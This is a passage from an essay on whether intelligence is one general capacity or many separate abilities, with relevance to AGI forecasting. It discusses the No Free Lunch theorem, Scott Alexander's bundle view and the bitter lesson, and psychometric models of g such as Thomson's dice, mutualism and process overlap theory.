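Goldfeder and colleagues say that people believe their intelligence is general because they can't see what they are unable to do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Ordinary computers now beat him easily, using programs that aren't particularly hard to write. Chess must therefore be easier than it looks, and humans must be bad at it. We call Carlsen good only because we compare him with other humans. If we misjudge our ability at chess this badly, we probably misjudge many of our other abilities too.

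They attribute the pattern to evolution. Walking across a crowded room feels easy because our ancestors' survival depended on movement, so we evolved to do it well, while chess feels hard because survival never depended on it. For computers, chess is easier than crossing a crowded room, a reversal that AI researchers call Moravec's paradox.

The example shows that human performance is a poor measure of how hard a task is, but it concerns how well we do a task, not how many tasks we can learn. Almost any child can learn both chess and bridge, although evolution prepared us for neither. Bats are far better than we are at echolocation, another of the paper's examples, yet some blind people have taught themselves to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Humans seem able to learn many things that our ancestors never needed, though often to a mediocre standard.

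Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that we only notice the tasks we can at least attempt. They say that the number of possible tasks is unimaginably large. For example, if objects are described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether each is red or heavy, there are 1,024 possible kinds of object. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort those kinds into two groups, a number with more than 300 digits, and nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. However, almost all of them are random lists, in which you could know where 1,023 kinds of object belong and would still have to guess the last one. These lists have no pattern to find, so failing to learn them is hardly a specifically human limitation.

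Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would have this intelligence if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. This measure has an advantage over a checklist of abilities, because developers can train a system for the items on a list, and no list can cover every ability.

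The proposal has two gaps. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately don't define what makes a task useful, but without a definition nobody can say which tasks belong in the test. They also treat learning speed as a single number. A system might learn programming languages in minutes and carpentry in months, so somebody would still have to decide how much each counts.

This goal is also surprising for people who believe in specialisation. A system that could quickly learn to beat humans at anything they do would have general intelligence in the sense used here, and more of it than any person has. That sounds rather like what Byrnes expects a single learning algorithm to achieve. Goldfeder and colleagues think it will take several different models working together, because the brain is "a system of systems". That could be true, but it is a claim about how to build the system, and their definition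 allows either design.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem. The mathematician David Wolpert published the first version in the 1990s. As Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states it, all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems, meaning that every possible problem is equally likely. For learning, the result can be written as

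$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} E(A,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} E(B,f)$$

Here A and B are any two learning methods, f ranges over all N possible problems, and E is a method's expected error rate on cases it hasn't seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with breakfast. Each morning for three days, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories. Consider two methods. One always predicts "tasty". The other predicts "tasty" on the first day and after that expects each day to be like the day before. The table gives the number of mistakes each one makes:

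| History | Always "tasty" | Same as yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both methods get 12 of the 24 predictions wrong. So does every other method, however clever, and so does tossing a coin.

Now suppose the cook buys oats in three-day batches, and each batch is equally likely to be good or bad, so only TTT and NNN can happen. The first method is still wrong half the time, but the second is wrong only one time in six. If the cook alternated good and bad oats instead, the second method would be wrong five times out of six, so how well a method does depends on the world in which someone uses it.

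Giving every history equal weight is a much stronger assumption than it looks. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, it means that the next breakfast is always fifty-fifty, whatever has happened before, so the assumption itself rules out learning from experience. A weaker result holds without it. Any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Wolpert agrees that the theorem doesn't describe the real world, and says that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool. He also warns that anyone defending a method has to assume that it fits the patterns the world actually has, not just that the world has patterns.

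The theorem also has a version for search problems, such as finding the shortest route for a delivery van. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when it holds for a given set of problems. All the problems must be equally likely, and the set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling which score goes with which solution in any problem always produces another problem in the set. The set of real delivery problems doesn't meet this second condition. Two routes that differ by one turn usually have similar lengths, so a search program can start with a decent route and improve it step by step. Shuffling the lengths would destroy that similarity and create problems that delivery firms don't face. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problems met in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

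General intelligence also depends on whether different subjects have similar patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do, because real data are usually simple. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Very few possible datasets are simple in this sense, since at most 1 in 512 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by ten or more bits. Yet the real datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tested could be compressed a great deal.

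They then took neural networks designed to recognise images and trained them on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged as images. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though these images had no spatial pattern. Language models also assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones, even before any training. So a single learner with a bias towards simple explanations can do well in subjects that seem to have nothing in common. These were modest tasks, and they don't show that one system can run a company. But the experiments undermine the idea that each subject needs its own kind of learner.

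The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best at everything, but it allows one that is good at the wide range of structured problems found in the world. Goldfeder and colleagues make a sound argument when they use it against definitions of AGI that cover literally every computable task. Their argument is weaker when they use it to suggest that the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry, because a result about the average over all possible problems doesn't imply anything about a particular pair of them.

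Goldfeder and colleagues' better argument is that if a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the amount for each task shrinks towards zero. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design and training aimed at that one problem. But the argument assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, whereas learning to read helps with both law and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and say that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger for a given set of tasks.

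They also accept that one system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each request to the right one. Some large language models already send different inputs through different parts of their networks. Such a system could do almost anything its users asked, even though it might look like a patchwork to an engineer.

### Strange intelligence

If abilities are separate, an AI need not have them in the same proportions as a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) develops this idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant systems", which far exceed humans in some areas and fall well below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and other patterns "strange intelligence". They expect AI to be strange even within a single subject, where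 it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

Proponents of the patchwork view think it is a mistake to place all minds on one scale from stupid to brilliant. Any overall score requires someone to list the kinds of task and decide how much each one counts, and there is no single correct way to do this. Suppose one system scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in understanding everyday scenes, while another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the first system wins by 67.5 to 65. If everyday scenes count for 60% of the total, the second wins by 66 to 62.

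This problem arises only when each system is better at something, because a system that beats another at every task ranks higher under any weighting. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often two real systems each beat the other at some tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise this when they say a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. They are right that no weighting is uniquely correct, but a rough scale could still be useful if most weightings gave similar rankings.

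Their practical advice holds up better. A ridiculous mistake isn't enough to show that an AI lacks general intelligence. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Similarly, optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and we don't conclude that people are unintelligent.

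High scores can also mislead. A person who does well on an IQ test will probably be good at many other things, because those abilities tend to go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is a fact about humans. An AI could get the same score without having the other abilities, so its makers would have to test for those separately.

A single learning method could also produce an uneven pattern of abilities if the training data covered some subjects thoroughly and others hardly at all, so unevenness doesn't show that a system is a patchwork inside. It doesn't imply that progress will be slow, either. Schneider warns that people who wait for AI to become just like us, as a sign that superintelligence is near, may be caught off guard. A system could be far ahead of humans at designing weapons or running companies without being just like us.

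## The case that intelligence is a bundle of correlated abilities

"Intelligence" can be a useful word even if no single capacity lies behind it. Scott Alexander argues this in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by comparing intelligence with strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, squeezing a grip meter and many other contests. We can use one word for all of these because the results nearly always agree, without believing in a Platonic essence of strength.

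Alexander describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations", and a bundle can turn out to be useless. If grip strength didn't correlate with arm strength, and neither helped predict who would win a fight, we should stop talking about strength and name the separate abilities instead. People can also expect the word to settle comparisons that it can't. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting weights, and there would be no further fact about which of them is really stronger. Similarly, we can say that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but not whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

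### How closely the abilities go together

Alexander supports the comparison by noting that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and grip strength in the two hands correlates at 0.76. He concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is.

If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that, of two students picked at random, the one who is better at maths will also be better at the verbal section about 76% of the time. That is strong enough to make "intelligence" a useful shorthand, but it leaves plenty of exceptions. Alexander mentions the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks it is right to be surprised both that the best chess player in the world scored no higher than many professors and that someone who stood out only for chess still came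 in the top 1% or so.

Other data give higher correlations for both pairs. The College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report* covers 37,688 eleventh-grade students in Connecticut in 2019, and their scores on the two sections correlated at 0.84. Luck on the day pulls such a figure down, because it affects each section separately. Statisticians correct for this with the reliability of each section, which measures how consistent its scores are:

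$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{0.84}{\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.92}} \approx 0.90$$

*A GWAS for grip strength in cohorts of children* (Abbondanza, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that grip strength in one hand correlated with grip strength in the other at 0.92 among 5,450 British children and 0.87 among 1,162 Australian children.

But two hands are a poor match for two school subjects, because squeezing with the left hand is the same task as squeezing with the right. Comparing different muscles would be fairer. *Factors associated with muscle strength in 10–16-year-old trained male children and adolescents* cites correlations among healthy females of only 0.50 between grip and back strength, and 0.53 between grip and thigh strength. By that comparison, intelligence is a tighter bundle than strength, which helps Alexander's case. However, the two SAT sections are both timed written tests of what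 schools teach, and they are little evidence of whether a good reader can also calm an angry customer or find the way home.

Psychologists disagree about why human test scores correlate, but the bundle view doesn't depend on the answer. In *The Role of Non-Cognitive Factors in the SAT Remains Unclear*, for example, Conway and Hao (2020) treat the overlap between the two SAT sections as an index of overall ability but deny that any general ability produces it. Alexander could accept their position and still use the word "intelligence".

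### The bitter lesson

Alexander also thinks that researchers who believed in "intelligence" built better AI. He recalls that sophisticated researchers in the 2000s and 2010s dismissed the idea as a way of avoiding hard work. They expected progress to come from linguists who understood grammar and neuroscientists who understood vision. OpenAI then trained very large neural networks on very large amounts of text, which worked much better than the expert approach.

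In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that seventy years of AI research show that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human expertise. In 1997 a program defeated Kasparov at chess mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, teams that used statistics and much more computation beat teams that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes.

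Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. Suppose expert rules improve a program as much as ten times the computing power would. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a rival program without the rules will catch up in under seven years. The first team could buy faster computers too, but Sutton says built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computing power less useful.

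If a learning method can produce the parts of an intelligent system by itself, we can no longer infer much from the number of parts about how long the work will take. Thousands of them might develop during a single training run. This is a serious problem for the view that software would become intelligent as programmers wrote its modules one at a time. Minsky's block-building robot needed hundreds of small programs, so people naturally inferred that a general system would need vastly more and take correspondingly longer to build.

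The bitter lesson doesn't show that the trained system will be simple inside, though. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that programmers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. A simple training method could produce a mind full of specialised parts, just as the simple process of variation and natural selection produced eyes, livers and immune systems.

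A general method can produce a narrow system. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess, and each of Sutton's examples is a success in one field. Language models are better evidence for Alexander, because a single trained network can translate, write programs and answer legal questions.

The lesson might not hold forever. On the forum LessWrong, Tomas B. describes a possibility that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about, though Sutton showed little interest. Hand-built knowledge may have lost because skilled labour stayed scarce while computing power became cheap. If AI makes skilled labour plentiful, it might become practical to build systems from enormous numbers of expert rules, with AI writing the modules one at a time, much faster than people could.

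### Feedback without an essence

Some forecasters expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes good enough to improve AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Critics sometimes object that this treats intelligence as a mysterious substance. Alexander replies that strength is only a bundle of correlated abilities, yet a small "strength explosion" still makes sense. If a box of steroids has a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, whoever opens it can take the steroids and become even stronger.

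He thinks intelligence has already increased itself in this way. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them learn from each other's records, and later discovered that adding iodine to the diet slightly raises IQ in iodine-deficient populations. AI might do the same by designing better chips, which would let developers train larger networks.

Alexander adds that his argument shows only that an intelligence explosion is "coherent, not that it will actually happen". Suppose there are several boxes of steroids, each harder to open than the last. A man with a strength of 100 opens the first, and the steroids raise him to 120. The second takes a strength of 115 to open and raises him to 140. If the third takes 150, he is stuck. How far he gets depends on how much harder each box is to open and how much strength each dose adds, which we can't work out from a definition of strength.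 For AI, the corresponding questions are how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and how much it helps.

The feedback loop may not even need the whole bundle of abilities, since an AI that improved only at chip design and programming could still speed up the development of AI. The correlations affect whether other abilities improve too. If larger networks are better at most things, as Alexander believes, then an AI that designs better chips will indirectly produce AIs that are better at law and biology. Otherwise, the loop might produce AIs that are extraordinary at chip design but mediocre at law.

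Correlations between abilities across people aren't enough to tell us whether an AI's abilities will improve together. People with a strong grip tend to have strong legs, but exercising your hand won't strengthen your legs. Steroids, by contrast, help all the muscles. Alexander's argument works best if extra computing power and data are like steroids. Training an AI on one type of problem could be more like exercising one hand.

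### When the abilities come apart

The main objection to Alexander's view is that AI systems can lack whole functions that nearly every person has. Almost everyone who sits an IQ test has a working long-term memory, a grasp of language, some control over their movements and the ability to pursue simple goals. Critics on LessWrong argued that these shared functions are a large part of why human abilities correlate, and that AI systems don't necessarily have them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do well on a bar exam, but it had no long-term memory of its own and so couldn't represent a client over several meetings. It also makes little sense to ask whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car, because they differ so much that a single word like "smart" can leave out what a user needs to know about them.

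Others replied that this objection had been stronger a few years earlier. By 2023, most of the impressive gains came from larger models and more data, not from separate additions for each kind of task. More computation might therefore raise many of an AI system's abilities together, as good general health does for people. That would explain why each model tends to beat the one before it, but a larger model can still lack a function that its design doesn't provide.

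In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) accepts that intelligence is a bundle of abilities and asks what holds them together. The paper borrows the philosophical idea of a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying cause. Members of a species, for instance, resemble each other because they share ancestors and breed with each other. A person's abilities are held together partly by supporting one another. Someone whose short-term memory suffers under stress, for example, can rely more on what they already know. On this account, a system with all the right abilities isn't generally intelligent if it loses them when conditions change slightly.

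Reynolds's main example is a 2025 test of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives equal weight to ten abilities. A system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing new long-term memories gets 9 points out of a possible 20 for the pair. Reynolds objects that slowness is less serious than being unable to store memories, because a slow system can still learn from its experience. In October 2025 he wrote that many models scored zero for long-term storage and used long inputs or searches of outside documents to compensate.

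Reynolds suggests weighting each ability by how central it is, based largely on human test data. His illustrative weights make this problem worse. They give long-term storage only 7%, so a system that was perfect at everything else and stored nothing would score 93, compared with 90 under equal weights. His more useful proposal is to retest systems after a delay, without access to the earlier conversation, and see whether a score of 70% has dropped to 30%.

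Even then, it isn't obvious that outside aids should count against a system. A lawyer who keeps careful files can serve clients well despite a poor memory. Reynolds would accept aids that extend an ability but not ones that substitute for a missing one. That distinction matters if we want to know what the model itself can do, but an employer who wants the work done has less reason to care.

### Between one capacity and many

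*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides AI researchers into "realists", who think intelligence is a single universal capacity, and "pluralists", who think it is many capacities that no common scale can measure. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that realism as they define it combines two separable beliefs, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Alexander accepts the first, and his argument doesn't depend on the second. He also rejects the strongest form of pluralism, which holds that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is a mistake. Oldenburg and colleagues themselves note a problem with that position, which is that the word "intelligence" no longer distinguishes anything if it covers every strategy that helps some creature survive.

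Alexander agrees with Byrnes that a fairly simple learning method can produce very broad abilities. He describes animal brains, including ours, as networks arranged in a "mildly clever" way that lets them learn efficiently. But Byrnes thinks language models lack the core of intelligence, while Alexander treats the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the same sort as that between a cow and a chimpanzee. His account doesn't require a threshold at which a system suddenly becomes general.

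Alexander agrees with Hanson that "intelligence" summarises many abilities, and that a system can be good at some and bad at others. They disagree about whether anyone can improve most of them at once. Hanson thinks there is no single place to improve such a system, while Alexander suggests three: the size of the network, its arrangement and its training data. The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 supports Alexander's view, because developers didn't have to write a new module for each thing the later models could do.

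## What the correlation between human test scores shows

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why the abilities we call intelligence are correlated. Alexander can call someone intelligent without knowing the reason, but we need to know it to determine whether intelligence is one capacity.

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, g, contributes to performance on all of them, and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Some tests depend on g more than others. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) mentions that g mattered more for Spearman's pupils' results in classics than for their ability to tell musical pitches apart.

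Later researchers found the same positive correlations across many tests, populations and cultures. According to Krakauer, the first principal component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. The remaining variance also has a structure. The psychologist John Carroll surveyed many studies in 1993 and found a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

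Two findings suggest that g is more than a by-product of the tests people happen to use. Researchers have extracted g from separate sets of tests, which different people designed to measure different abilities, and the resulting g factors correlate at more than 0.95. A person's g also helps predict success at work, level of education and health.

These results are what we would expect if g were like temperature. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains that the readings of several mediocre thermometers rise and fall together because one real thing affects them all. But g could also be like an economic index, which summarises many prices or sales figures without causing any of them.

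### Thomson's dice

Spearman had a more mathematical argument for a common cause. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor. If that factor is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. A test with a loading of 0.8 should therefore correlate twice as strongly with every other test as one with a loading of 0.4. Spearman found roughly this pattern in real scores and thought only a general factor could produce it.

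The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson produced the same pattern with dice. In the experiment that Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, describes, there were ten imaginary tests and 145 dice. Each die stood for one factor in a boy's mind, and his score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five of the ten. The correlation between two tests depends on how many dice they share:

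$$r = \frac{\text{dice in both tests}}{\sqrt{\text{dice in test 1} \times \text{dice in test 2}}}$$

One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and analysed the totals as if they were exam marks. By Spearman's criterion, a general factor should give a value of about 1. The dice gave an average of 1.04, although no die counted towards all the tests.

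Thomson had arranged these dice by hand, but in later work he showed that a random arrangement would do. Suppose a mind has N modules, all equally important, and that being good at one has no connection with being good at another. One test draws at random on a fraction p₁ of the modules, and a second draws on a fraction p₂. The first uses p₁N modules and the second p₂N. On average, they share p₁p₂N. The dice formula then gives

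$$r = \frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N \times p_2N}} = \sqrt{p_1p_2}$$

With 1,000 modules and tests that each use half of them, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 modules, so they correlate at 0.5. Suppose someone sits ten such tests. By the same calculation that gave 80% for the three tests in the table of Ann, Ben and the others, the first principal component accounts for

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.5}{10} = 55\%$$

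of the variance. That is well inside the human range, yet this imaginary mind has no general faculty at all.

Hanson is therefore right that unrelated modules would produce a g factor if most tasks used many of them. By the formula, each test must use about 33–56% of all the modules for the first component to account for 40–60% of the variance across ten tests. If each test used only 10%, the first component would account for 19%.

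The model can also explain the two findings that seemed to favour a single cause. If every test uses half the modules, the average scores on two separate sets of twenty tests correlate at 0.5/0.525, or about 0.95. Each average is a good estimate of the total quality of a person's modules, so it hardly matters which tests are included. A job that also used half the modules would correlate with the average of ten tests at about 0.67, though factors such as motivation and luck would lower that figure.

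Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed what he was trying to explain. If any module can help with any test, each module is a small piece of general ability. And √(p₁p₂) equals √p₁ times √p₂, which is Spearman's product of loadings in a different notation. The psychologist Cyril Burt made a similar point in 1940, writing that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if we insist on counting the grains. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, agree with Burt and say that current evidence isn't enough to decide between Spearman and Thomson.

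The grains still matter for forecasting, because Hanson's argument that there is no one place to improve intelligence depends on them.

A bigger problem for Thomson is that each test has to use so much of the mind. It is hard to believe that repeating a list of digits uses a third of anyone's modules. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, and that brain damage can have very specific effects. If every test used a random half of 1,000 equal modules, losing 20 modules would lower every score by about 2% and destroy no single ability. Patients who lose only the ability to recognise faces don't fit this model. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust some of Jensen and Eysenck's other examples are, but such injuries are evidence against completely random sampling. They are easier to reconcile with Thomson's original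 dice, most of which counted towards only one test.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Abilities could also start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) calls this mutualism and compares it to the ecology of lakes. Suppose lakes with clean water also tend to have more kinds of plants and fish. Plants, fish and water affect one another, so the correlation need not have a single hidden cause. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop good strategies for solving problems, which let the child use memory more efficiently.

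In the model, each ability grows and then levels off. Its final level is

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}x_j$$

where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach by itself and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The values of K averaged 3 and were independent of one another, and every M was 0.05. Since each ability gets help from 15 others, a typical one levels off where x = 3 + 0.75x, which is 12, or four times what it would have reached alone.

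The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well, because a higher K for one ability also raises all the others by a smaller amount. For example, if one person's K for memory is higher by 1, then according to the equation, memory ends up 1.14 higher and each of the other 15 abilities ends up 0.19 higher.

When the researchers removed the links between abilities, the correlations disappeared. When they kept the links out but made the values of K correlate at 0.5, as a shared biological resource might, the results looked almost the same as under mutualism. It would therefore be hard to tell from the final scores alone whether abilities correlate because they share a cause or because they strengthen one another.

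But the two explanations differ on what people with a high g have in common. Under mutualism, one person may have a high g because of an excellent memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because none of their abilities is especially weak. So a search for a biological advantage they all share would fail.

### Skills that act as bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway (2019) defend process overlap theory, a more structured version of Thomson's idea that they introduced in 2016. It separates mental processes that are specific to one subject, such as language or spatial shapes, from executive processes. Executive processes control attention in almost any task, for example by ignoring distractions or keeping track of a goal. According to the theory, tests correlate mainly because they share executive processes, but there is no general ability because no single process is necessary for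 every item on every test. On this view, IQ is an index of several specific abilities, as in the economic comparison.

According to the theory, people can compensate for a weak process within one subject by using another from the same subject. For example, someone who doesn't know a word may work out its meaning from the sentence. But a strong executive process can't make up for a weak one. Suppose a puzzle has two parts that require different executive processes, and a person has a 90% chance of getting through one and a 50% chance of getting through the other. The chance of getting through both is 45%. Perfecting the stronger process raises it only to 50%, while perfecting the weaker one raises it to 90%. A weak executive process therefore limits performance on many tests, however much the person knows about each subject.

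### Evidence beyond the correlations

The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when an ability changes:

| Explanation | As children grow | If one ability improves or suffers damage |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause | Abilities rise together as the shared capacity grows | Others change only if the shared capacity does |
| Random sampling | No special pattern | Others change in proportion to the modules they share |
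| Mutualism | A high level in one ability speeds up growth in others | Effects spread gradually to linked abilities |
| Process overlap | Better executive processes help with most tests | Changes in executive processes have wide effects, and changes in one subject stay there |

The prediction about growth has had the most direct tests. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and better reasoners made larger gains in vocabulary. Mutualism explained the changes better than a model with a common g factor. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same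 pattern in 227 children aged six to eight, tested three times.

The statistical method may have created this apparent evidence for mutualism. Suppose two children get the same score on a reasoning test, and one has a much better vocabulary. If the two abilities are correlated for any reason, that child probably reasons better than the score indicates and scored low by chance. That child's score will tend to rise on the next test, even if vocabulary does nothing to improve reasoning.

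Researchers had concluded from a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren that reasoning and a kind of memory strengthen each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) shows how much such a conclusion can depend on the choice of model. It fitted five models to simulated data with the same correlations as the study. In one, children with better memories appeared to make larger gains in reasoning. Two models that ran time backwards implied the opposite, a fourth showed no effect, and the fifth included no direct influence between the abilities. All five fitted the data extremely well. Sorjonen and colleagues had already challenged Kievit's 2017 result on similar grounds. The developmental evidence therefore supports mutualism less than the number of positive studies suggests.

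A better test would be to train one ability and measure whether the others improve, because an experiment can separate cause from coincidence. Van der Maas and colleagues reported in a 2017 review that such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities. This makes it unlikely that every ability helps every other as strongly as in the simulation, where raising one ability's limit made each of the other 15 gain a sixth as much as that ability did. However, mutualism can produce a g factor even when most of the links between abilities are missing and a few are harmful. The final levels in the model also don't depend on where an ability starts, so practice that leaves its limit unchanged would have no lasting effect. Weak transfer therefore doesn't rule out mutualism, which makes the theory harder to test.

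Schooling is a much longer kind of training. The review *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* concludes that the evidence is against a direct effect of education on g. Those who believe in a common cause can explain this by saying that schools teach particular skills without changing the underlying capacity, while mutualists can say that no such capacity exists.

Process overlap theory has a mixed record. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, analysed data from 237 young adults who took four reasoning tests and twelve tests of executive processes. In one of the twelve, they had to judge a number's value and ignore its size on the screen. Participants responded in 670 milliseconds on average when the size was misleading and 629 when it was neutral. The theory predicts that people who slow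 down less in such situations reason better. But the measures of specific executive processes had only small and inconsistent correlations with reasoning, between 0.02 and −0.22. General slowness correlated more strongly with reasoning, at −0.17 to −0.36.

An experiment reported in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gave the theory more support. People solved visual reasoning puzzles while doing a second task. They did worse on the puzzles when the second task occupied their control of attention, but not when it only occupied their short-term memory for sounds or images. So controlling attention does seem to matter for reasoning, even though psychologists haven't found a short list of separate processes that explains why some people reason better than others. Deary and colleagues make the more basic objection that tests of executive processes are too similar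 to intelligence tests to explain people's scores on them.

Genetics rules out the simplest version of a common cause, a single gene for intelligence. Decades of research never found one (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021, *Evolving networks of human intelligence*). But many genes could still act through one capacity, just as many genes affect a person's height.

Brain measurements give some support to a shared biological influence. Deary and colleagues report that the general condition of the brain's connecting fibres accounts for about 10% of the differences in g, and that adding other measurements raises the figure to 20%, at least in older people. They suggest that several partly unrelated features of the brain combine to make it more or less efficient overall. On this view, Spearman would be right that something general limits performance on a wide range of tests, but it would have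 many biological causes and no single location in the brain.

Van der Maas and colleagues think that common resources, shared processes and mutual help may all contribute, which seems the most plausible reading of this evidence. Correlations can rule out a mind in which every test has its own module and the modules neither share anything nor affect each other, but they can't establish which of the remaining explanations is true. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares Thomson's model with Spearman's, calls the two "statistically indistinguishable" in its abstract but says that they offer radically different accounts of how the brain works. Thomson had reached the same conclusion from his dice in 1916. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't prove general ability existed, and he warned readers not to conclude that it was a fiction.

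### Differences between people and the design of a mind

Even a complete account of g would explain only why some people score higher than others. It might explain little about how anyone thinks. If all the computers in an office had the same processor but some had more memory, the ones with more memory would run most programs faster. A statistician who timed them would find a strong general factor and trace it to memory. No computer could run a program without its processor, but the processor would contribute nothing to the correlations because it is the same in every machine.

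Deutsch's universal explainers could be like these computers, with a shared capacity that g doesn't measure. Hanson could also be right about modules even if g has a single cause, such as the brain-wide chemical resource he listed as a possibility.

Patterns across people can also differ from patterns within one person. Good typists are usually both faster and more accurate than poor ones, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, looked for such differences in four studies of Greek-speaking children. In one, they tested children three times, a year apart. The overall pattern of correlations was very stable, but the children who improved across many abilities in the first year were not the same ones who did in the second. In another, children aged five to seven had 30 sessions of attention training.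 Their scores on different tasks were much less closely connected within one child over time than across children.

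## Whether the human brain is specialised or general

Test scores measure how people differ, but they can't show whether one person's mind has many specialised parts. That requires evidence about the brain. The usual starting point is still Jerry Fodor's 1983 proposal that perception and language are modular and reasoning isn't.

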